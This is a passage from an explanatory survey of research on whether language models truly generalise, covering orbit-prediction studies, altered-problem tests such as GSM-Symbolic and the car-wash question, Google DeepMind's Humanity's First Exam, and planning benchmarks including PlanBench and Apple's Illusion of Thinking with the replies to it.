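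which does not include distance at all. For comparison, they gave the true state to a very simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information.

A transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Training on the next token does little to teach a model to distinguish two boards with the same legal moves. The training on game records still helped the transformer learn which colour had more pieces. It reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

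Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence of scientific understanding, even for solar systems that were not in the training data, because those systems came from the same simulation and the question was the same. A scientist who trusted the model because it predicted orbits accurately could ask it for a force and get a meaningless number.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Before training, the tokens for two neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system, so the model has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the released model had learned only a rough map of these positions, so it could not work out the distances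 it needs for the law of gravity.

Rarity matters here too, because dividing space into more intervals means that each token appears less often in training. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues measured the quality of the map by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect map. For $D$ training tokens and $V$ intervals, they found

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

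Liu and colleagues then gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the models to cope with small errors in their own predictions. What the models learned now depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

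Two positions are enough because, over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + \vec{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec{a}_t$ is the acceleration that gravity causes. A model with two positions has to work out this acceleration, while a model with 100 can continue the curve. The models with more past positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force.

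This shows that a small transformer can represent the force, but it does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. The simulation kept the sun's mass fixed, so the models never had to learn how the force depends on it. Even if the force can be read from a network's activity, the model might not use it in a new task. Liu and colleagues also chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, which a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know.

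### Written steps and unfamiliar tasks

Writing out a chain of thought might help a model with unfamiliar tasks by letting it combine steps it already knows. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with short strings of letters and two operations. A "shift" moves each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, returning to A after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A "rotation" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the final one.

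When the pair of operations had appeared in training, the model got the whole chain right every time. When it had not, the model almost never did, even if it had practised both operations in other pairs. Zhao and colleagues scored the intermediate string and the final answer separately:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate string right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Shift–shift, shift–rotate, rotate–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
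| Shift–rotate, rotate–shift, rotate–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the model got the first step right and the second wrong. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model reverted to the most similar pair from training. The second row is striking because two shifts of 13 return every letter to itself, so the correct answer was the original string.

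In the last two rows, the model wrote the steps in the order it was trained on, which was the wrong order for the test. It still reached the right answer because these operations give the same result in either order. APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. Anyone who graded only the final answers would have concluded that the model had mastered the new task.

Zhao and colleagues then added examples of the missing kind to the training data. The model generally learned the new task quickly once these made up about 0.015% of the data. This is good evidence that the missing data caused the failure. It is also encouraging, because a rare case may need only a few examples. But someone has to know which case is missing, and that can be hard to guess, as Bhatia's easy boards show.

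They also offer a theorem, but it supports less than the experiments do. If $\Delta$ measures how far the test data differ from the training data, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap, and $B$ is the largest possible error, then with high probability

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + 2B\Delta + \text{a term that shrinks with more data}$$

This is an upper limit, so errors can grow as the data become less familiar, but they don't have to. Once $\Delta$ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least $B$ and excludes no possible level of error. A model could therefore perform well on an entirely new task without contradicting the theorem.

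Zhao and colleagues trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch. They report that the pattern also held for existing models of up to 14 billion parameters, though they did not control those models' earlier training data. The models trained from scratch learned to imitate worked steps but did not go through the reinforcement learning that makes a reasoning model.

Dziri and colleagues had raised a similar concern in *Faith and Fate* (2023) about problems that combine many small steps, such as multiplying long numbers. They argued that transformers often solve these by matching them to pieces of calculations seen in training, without learning a general procedure.

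### Small models that do generalise

Later work on multiplication suggests that the training method can matter more than model size. Kishor Alo's *এআই কেন সাধারণ গুণ করতে ভুল করে*, an article in a Bengali magazine, describes research by Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues. With standard training, models multiplied four-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A method called implicit chain of thought, which trains a model to do the intermediate steps without writing them down, raised this to 100%. An ordinary model reached 99% when the researchers also trained it to keep track of the running total, so the failure under standard training did not prove that the network was unable to multiply.

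Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 has a new rule, unlike multiplication, where the rules are always the same. The model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles, solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks with two attempts at each. This is the company's own figure. The same approach solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the test.

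Cognizant's researchers designed the model to preserve the two-dimensional layout of the grids and trained it on altered copies of the examples. Like Liu and colleagues, they made a small model generalise by building in knowledge of the problem. That is harder for a general assistant, which has to handle problems its developers did not foresee.

### What carries over to larger models

These results may not apply to commercial models, because the models in these experiments are tiny and were trained on very narrow data. Bhatia's model had no information about the 15-puzzle except a million solutions. A commercial model's training text probably includes explanations of the rules and of what a solved board looks like. Textbooks usually start with simple examples, so easy problems may be common in ordinary text even though random shuffling made them rare in Bhatia's data. A reasoning model can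 also check a move before choosing it, or write a program to solve the puzzle.

For these reasons, the experiments do not establish an error rate for frontier models (the most capable available), and Bhatia's result is not a reason to expect such a model to fail on a one-move board. Some of the mathematical results are limited in the same way. Quanta Magazine reports a proof that a single-layer transformer with too few parameters cannot solve certain tasks that require combining several facts. Peng, one of the researchers, cautioned that the proof is not easy to extend to modern models, which have scores of layers.

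The experiments show that a high average score can hide complete failure on a rare group of cases, whatever the model's size. Bhatia's 3,000 test boards had only about a 0.1% chance of including one within 20 moves of the solution. Similarly, a hospital that tests a model on 3,000 consecutive patients will almost certainly learn nothing about a condition that affects one patient in three million. Testers have to look for such cases deliberately, and what seems difficult to a person is a poor guide to where to look.

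Large models may fail for different reasons. Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of planets in five simulated solar systems. The models received the true force at 10 of the 450 moments in each system and had to predict the rest. Most of their predictions were poor. Newton's law was almost certainly in their training data, so the more likely problem is that they did not recognise that it applied. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. The test was small, and all three models are now old.

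Larger models have also fallen back on familiar patterns, much as Zhao's did. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 at games whose rules they had to work out without instructions. The models repeatedly misidentified the games as familiar ones such as Tetris and Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since reported far higher scores for newer models, so this mistake may now be less common or easier to correct.

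Success is as hard to interpret as failure. *Let's teach an LLM to play a game* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that many supposedly new tasks are similar enough to a large model's training data that the model could succeed by interpolating between known examples. The post treats reasoning models as a separate, harder case.

Researchers can partly close the gap by studying larger models whose training data is public. Kandpal and colleagues did this for trivia questions by counting the relevant training documents. Counting how often a kind of reasoning occurs is harder, because the same step can be worded in many ways. Outsiders cannot make either count for commercial models, so they have to rely on indirect methods such as altered-problem tests.

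## Easy or familiar problems with small changes

Altered-problem tests make a small change to a known problem. They need no access to the training data and work in any subject with clear answers, including medical exams. For example, a model might correctly answer that 12 pens at £3 each cost £27 after a 25% discount. A tester then changes the 12 pens to 16 notebooks. A model that has learned how discounts work will answer £36, while one that has memorised the original may still answer £27.

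The original and altered problems need the same knowledge and steps, so a fall in accuracy cannot mean that the model never learned percentages. A leaked answer to the original doesn't help with the altered version. But the change must keep the difficulty the same. A problem about seventeen pens at £3.85 needs the same steps but harder arithmetic, so a model that gets it wrong may simply be bad at multiplying.

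One altered question is weak evidence of what a model can do. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) gave GPT-4 many versions of simple tasks such as counting, sorting and multiplying. Its accuracy varied with the wording and, when counting, with what it had to count. Someone who tested only one kind of list could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether GPT-4 can count. The paper calls this mistake the "fixed-effect fallacy", which means treating results from a few examples as if they held for every example the tester might have chosen.

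### Early tests with arithmetic and family puzzles

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of familiar tasks. In one, a model had to add in base 9, which has no digit 9, so that 45 + 36 makes 82. They also asked simpler questions to check that the model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but did much worse in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, so rarity seems to have mattered, as it did with McCoy and colleagues' ciphers. People would also find base 9 harder. Wu and colleagues accepted that people might do worse under time pressure, but argued that they need not when they have plenty of time to think.

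Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple built *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, though GPT-4o lost less than one percentage point. In a second variant, each problem also included a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. The added sentences lowered accuracy by up to 65 points, and by 17.5 points for the early reasoning model o1-preview.

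In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that chance could explain much of the variation in scores on questions with new names and numbers. Each set had only 100 questions, so a model with a constant 80% chance of answering each one correctly would score from about 71% to 89% across 50 sets by luck alone. The new numbers also tended to be larger, which made the arithmetic harder. Chance cannot explain the biggest falls in score on the variant with the extra sentence, but some of those sentences are ambiguous. A pupil might reasonably think that a problem mentions small kiwis because the picker throws them away.

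*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested models on one short puzzle: if Alice has four brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister, but many models answered two. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, answered correctly only about two thirds of the time. Changing only the numbers of brothers and sisters could also change a model's accuracy a lot. Later reasoning models did much better on the original puzzle, but the same group found that accuracy still varied widely on harder versions.

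These studies called their problems easy without measuring how people did on the same questions.

### Walk or drive to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread online about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. The question closely resembles a much more common one, whether to walk or drive a short distance, where the usual answer is to walk.

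The often repeated figure that only 11 of 53 models got it right comes from Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published by Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models through one service. He sent each model the question without other instructions and required it to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a field with its reasoning. Wunderlich clearly describes this forced choice, although the Romanian site TechRider reports that there was none.

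On the first call, 42 models chose walking. The 11 that chose driving included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GLM-5. Two of the 11, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, gave a bad reason for the right answer. According to TechRider, their stated reason was that walking might pollute more than driving, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy.

Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. He reported the results in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, posted on the forum Hacker News as felix089. Only five of the 11 models that were right on the first call were right consistently. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, so its success on the first call was partly luck. About 9% of the 53 models were reliably right, compared with 21% on a single call.

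In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks explains the error as a conflict between the short distance, which training text strongly associates with walking, and the need to have the car at the car wash. This fits the theory that models favor probable answers, though nobody has counted such questions in the training data. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, similarly says in an IBM article that models can make such mistakes when they haven't seen this kind of question before.

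The IBM article also describes people who blamed the question for giving too little information. The question does leave out where the car is, and the models had to choose an answer without being able to ask. Walking would be right if the car were already at the car wash. But the models that answered wrongly were not assuming the car was there. They typically recommended walking because it saves fuel and is better for the environment, which would make no sense if there were no car at home to drive.

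Later results are mixed. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll of six models, five chose to drive. GPT-5.2, which had failed in February, was right this time, and GLM 5, which had passed, was wrong. In a larger Opper poll with the same title, 36 of 49 votes were for walking, close to the February result. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, chose to drive in another Opper poll and gave the right reason, but that was only one answer. The question is now famous, so later models may have learned the answer from discussions of it. A fairer test would pose the same difficulty in a different situation, such as whether to walk or drive to a garage that is going to change the car's tyres.

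### How reliable are people?

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording, which people with a high-school education should be able to answer. Nine people who took the test averaged 83.7%. Its team used to state on the website that this was higher than the score of every model tested, including the best, Claude Fable, at 81.9%. The team has since struck out that statement, presumably because a newer model has caught up.

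The difference between the model's 81.9% and the nine people's average of 83.7% is not strong evidence that people were better. If their scores typically differed from the group's average by ten points, the average for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 91%. The model's score is also uncertain by several points, because the test's roughly 200 questions are only a sample of those its designers could have asked.

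*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and models short everyday problems about cause and effect, then changed one word so that the right answer changed too. Similar changes caused similar errors in both. When people saw the same problems twice, the correlation between their first and second results was 0.60, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. They were much more likely to get a problem wrong the second time if they had got it wrong the first time, so their errors were concentrated in particular problems.

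In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, one small model, gemma-4-12b, matched individual people's answers as closely as those people matched their own earlier answers. A wrong answer to an altered problem therefore doesn't by itself show that a model reasons differently from people. To show that, testers also need to give people the same problems, preferably more than once.

### Humanity's First Exam

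*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, is the most thorough test of easy questions. It combines altered problems with repeated attempts. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

They began with popular social-media posts of new models making elementary mistakes. From these and other sources, they assembled 500 trial prompts and sorted them into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or following a formatting instruction. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, that each tested one ability. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable by common sense or by looking, and a model's failure on it had to seem absurd.

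Kelly and colleagues also tested each candidate seed four times on each of five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept only the seeds that at least one model got wrong at least once, which left 321.

The finished exam has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four, across 20 abilities. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but not the logic. Images appear in 316 of the prompts, and the other 228 are text only. One image prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

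Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, which answered each prompt six times without web search or the ability to run code. The main score extends pass^4 from a single prompt to a family of four. A model gets full credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four attempts, a total of 16 correct answers.

On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly, and each of them solved every family at least once. But on average they got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth, with 80.5%. Outside the top five, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

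Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. Its 92.4% score is lower because a family counts as correct only if all 16 answers are right.

Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Many of these errors probably come from misreading the picture rather than from faulty inference.

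This may be why using more computation before answering improved models far less on visual prompts than on text and symbolic ones. A chain of thought lets a model work through letters or numbers one at a time, because it can copy them exactly from the prompt. It helps less if the model has already misread the picture, since each step then builds on the same mistake. Some systems can zoom in on part of an image or use a program to measure it, which might help, but the exam did not allow models to run code.

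### Failures concentrated in a few prompts

The gap between 97% on a single try and 85.8% over 16 answers looks large. It is smaller than it would be if the errors were spread evenly. With a 3% chance of error on every answer, independent of all the others, the share of families with no errors would be

$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

or 61%. Even at 98% accuracy it would be only 72%, which is lower than the score of any of the top five models. Their errors must therefore be concentrated.

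How concentrated the errors are depends on what the difficult prompts look like. In each row below, 3% of all answers are wrong, and only the distribution of the errors changes.

| Where the errors occur | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---:|
| Evenly across all prompts | 61% |
| In 6% of prompts, each wrong half the time, one to a family | 78% |
| In 3.3% of prompts, each wrong nine times in ten, one to a family | 87% |
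| In 6% of prompts, each wrong half the time, two to a family | 88% |

The average for the top five is close to the values in the last two rows. Either a model fails a few prompts nearly every time, or it tends to fail several variants in the same family together. Real errors are probably a mixture of the two, with occasional slips.

Kelly and colleagues' finding about visual errors supports this but doesn't fully explain the result. Even if every error came from prompts with images and was equally likely on all of them, only about 67% of families would be free of errors. The difficulty must lie in particular pictures, questions or narrow abilities. The team's confidence intervals allow for this grouping. Rojas reports that the team recalculated the scores 10,000 times from random samples of whole families, so four variants that succeed or fail together do not count as four separate pieces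 of evidence.

If a model gets a prompt wrong nine times in ten, asking it three times and taking the most common answer will usually return a wrong answer, and the agreement between attempts will make that answer look more trustworthy. The same method would cut an error rate of 3% to about 0.3% if errors were scattered at random. Success on one picture of coffee mugs is also limited evidence that the model will succeed on the next.

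### Questions chosen because models failed them

The exam's scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately left out the questions that all five models on their panel answered correctly every time. Suppose models always answer 9,900 of 10,000 easy questions correctly and get the other 100 right half the time. They would score 99.5% on the whole set, but 50% on a test that kept only the questions that caused an error, which are those 100.

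Choosing questions this way makes sense for finding weaknesses, since a test that every model passes doesn't reveal any. It also makes the high single-try scores more impressive, because the leading models got at least 96% on questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong. But nobody can use the 85.8% figure to estimate the failure rate in an office or a hospital without knowing how common such questions are there.

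The selection also complicates comparisons between models. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, frontier models made significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months. Some of that is probably real improvement, but a newer model can also score higher just because its weak points differ from those of the five models used to select the questions. Some seed questions may not have been difficult to begin with. If each of the five models had a 95% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, there would still be about a 64% chance of at least one error in their 20 attempts, which is enough for the question to qualify.

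Kelly and colleagues also tested people, and the results do not show that people are more reliable than the models. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly and that raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so about 37% of the seeds must have had one wrong answer. The best models scored above 90.8% on a single attempt, although their figure covers the variants as well as the seeds. The main score has no human equivalent because raters did not have to answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each. If the raters' errors were independent, they would get all 16 answers right in only about 21% of families, but people's errors cluster too, so their real score would probably be higher.

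Google has kept 432 of the 544 prompts private to make contamination less likely. It is also running a public competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Rojas expects the winning entries to help shape later versions of the exam. If they do, Google will again be choosing questions because models fail them, so scores could stay the same or fall even as models improve. To measure progress, it would also need to keep testing new models on the old questions.

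## Planning tasks, logic puzzles and unfamiliar games

A planning task gives the model a starting situation, a goal and the permitted actions, and the model has to find a series of actions that reaches the goal. A program can generate thousands of these tasks, so testers don't have to build a test from questions that models have already got wrong.

The usual example is a few coloured blocks on a table. A hand can hold one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, gave GPT-4 a task in which the red block stood on the blue one and the yellow block on the orange one. The goal was to get the orange block onto the red one. GPT-4 answered with six steps:

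1. Take the yellow block off the orange one.
2. Put the yellow block on the table.
3. Take the red block off the blue one.
4. Put the red block on the table.
5. Pick up the orange block.
6. Put the orange block on the red one.

The plan works, although steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary. A plan that began with the orange block would have failed at once, because the yellow one was on top of it.

A program can check any such plan by updating a list of facts after each step. For example, the hand must be holding a block to put it on the table, and afterwards the block is on the table and the hand is empty. The plan fails if a required fact is missing at any step or if the goal isn't met at the end. Since the checker needs no answer key, a correct plan gets full credit even if nobody has thought of it before.

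Testers can also make the tasks as hard as they like. Three blocks can stand in 13 different arrangements, five in 501 and ten in almost 59 million. Testers can then compare a model with classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a plan.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar names

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built PlanBench and has tested successive models on it. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 solved about a third of 600 tasks with three to five blocks. People did much better. An earlier version of the paper, also from 2023, reported a preliminary human score of 70% even when the plan had to be the best possible one.

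The researchers then changed the names and kept everything else the same. In one version, the actions and objects had misleading names, and in another they had random strings of characters. The prompt still stated all the rules. A classical planner treats names as mere labels, so the change makes no difference to it. The next table shows how many of the 600 tasks each system solved without first seeing a worked example. The later results come from Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

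| System | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 600 | 600 | 600 |

GPT-4 still solved only about 10% of the tasks when the researchers gave it a key for translating the blocks' new names back, so failing to recognise the renamed blocks was not its only difficulty. The result fits the theory that models do better on familiar text, though the table doesn't separate the effect of rare words from that of the extra effort of keeping track of them.

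The reasoning model o1-preview did far better than the ordinary models, but it was still unreliable on larger tasks. It solved about 24% of 110 tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, each needing at least 20 steps. Of 100 tasks with goals that no plan could reach, it identified 27 as impossible, wrote a full and necessarily wrong plan for 54, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19.

### Apple's four puzzles

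In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), drew much wider attention to such failures. It tested models on four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player has to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue counters in a row have to change sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle is a version of block stacking.

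Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a chain of thought, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. Each had 25 tries at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per try. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero.

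The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles reached about the size at which the models began to fail. On larger puzzles they wrote less, although they were mostly far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini.

Giving the models a method for solving the puzzle didn't help either. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt included the standard procedure, which is to move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest disk and then move the others on top of it. Models still failed at about the same number of disks. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, but that is weaker evidence because the method in the prompt was to try every legal move and go back after a dead end, which leaves most of the searching to the model.

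Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes that it would have avoided by following the procedure consistently. In the Tower of Hanoi, it made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made an error before move 50 with 12. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are the same as the 10-disk solution, so it failed on moves that it could make correctly in the smaller puzzle.

The same model solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web and that the models had seldom seen them in training. If so, the result would directly support the idea that rarity causes errors, but they couldn't check this explanation because they had no access to the training data.

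### The replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days and argued that the failures came mainly from the way Apple had set up the test. He credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. His first objection was that long solutions don't fit within a model's output limit. A tower of $n$ disks needs at least $2^n - 1$ moves. If each move takes 10 tokens, the full list fits into 64,000 tokens only when

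$$10\,(2^n - 1) \le 64{,}000$$

The largest Tower of Hanoi puzzle whose full move list fits within the token limit has 12 disks. It needs 4,095 moves, or 40,950 tokens, while 13 disks need 8,191 moves, or 81,910 tokens. If the model also writes the list once in its chain of thought, the largest tower that fits has 11 disks.

The limit explains failures on the tallest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those with more than 12 disks. But it doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed at 7 or 8 disks. An eight-disk tower takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 moves.

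Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests that models chose to stop early, and cites outputs in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That could explain an unfinished list of moves, but it's a poor explanation for an illegal move near the beginning. Random token sampling doesn't explain the collapse either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of eight-disk towers with the usual random sampling, but failed at eight disks when Shojaee and colleagues made it always choose the most probable token.

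Lawsen's second objection was that models scored zero on some river crossings that were impossible. With a three-person boat, no solution exists for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues have dropped these puzzles too, but they point out that the models they tested had already failed at three pairs.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. The models knew the procedure, so they could write the program, and putting the procedure in the prompt didn't help. But they could not carry it out themselves over a hundred or more moves.

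Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, to rule out output length as the problem. The model still had trouble at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

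On river crossings that have a solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the models Apple tested. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs and a boat for four. That solution takes 197 crossings but is simple, because two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. Length alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The rarity of large crossings in training text cannot fully explain the failures either, since 100 pairs must be rarer than four.

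Another group got a language model through a far longer tower. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They split the task into single moves and gave each call to the model only the information it needed for the next one. For every move, they kept asking until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of any other, and they discarded answers whose form suggested that the model had become confused. If the model is right with probability $p$ and all its errors go to one alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability

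$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For $p = 0.99$, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of getting all the moves right, and a lead of four gives about 99%. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. But voting can't correct a step that the model usually gets wrong. Meyerson and colleagues also divided the task into steps themselves, which is easy with disks and much harder with, say, a building project.

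Apple's main observation holds despite these objections. The reasoning models of early 2025 failed at the Tower of Hanoi well before they reached their output limit, even when they knew the procedure. The drop in their reasoning effort is also real, though its cause is unclear. The results for six or more pairs in River Crossing have no value. The suggestion that such models face a fundamental barrier was too strong, because newer models can produce far longer plans.

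### Newer models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight kinds of task from an international planning competition. The largest block-stacking task had 477 blocks, compared with five in the PlanBench set, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one try at each task, without tools, and a program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. Corrêa and colleagues also repeated the whole test with all names replaced by random strings.

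| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is too small to prove that it is better, since its total could easily change by several tasks on another set. But the rise from zero to the level of specialised programs is far too large to be luck, and it overturns the earlier claim that language models cannot plan even in simple cases.

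Every model that could solve any tasks still solved fewer when the names were scrambled. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes and DeepSeek-R1 about two fifths, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. Its chains of thought show that it consistently recognised tasks by their structure for four of the eight kinds, including block stacking, and never for the other four, so training on similar tasks may have helped it with the first group. But it lost seven tasks in each group, so its success doesn't seem to depend on recognising the task. It also wrote much longer chains of thought when the names were scrambled, even for tasks it still solved, and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

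The total hides large differences between kinds of task:

| Task (45 of each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 | 30 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 44 | 23 |
| Miconic: take lift passengers to their floors | 36 | 45 |
| Blocksworld: stack blocks | 34 | 29 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 30 | 33 |
| Floortile: paint floor tiles in a pattern | 25 | 21 |
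| Rovers: coordinate vehicles on a planet | 16 | 31 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to marked places | 15 | 22 |

Models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern, such as making one sandwich after another, and worst on Rovers and Sokoban. In Sokoban, the player can push a box but not pull it, so one careless move can trap a box in a corner and make the task impossible. This may partly explain the poor Sokoban results, though Corrêa and colleagues did not test it. The model solves 68% of planning tasks overall, but that figure is far from its success rate on either the sandwich or the rover tasks.

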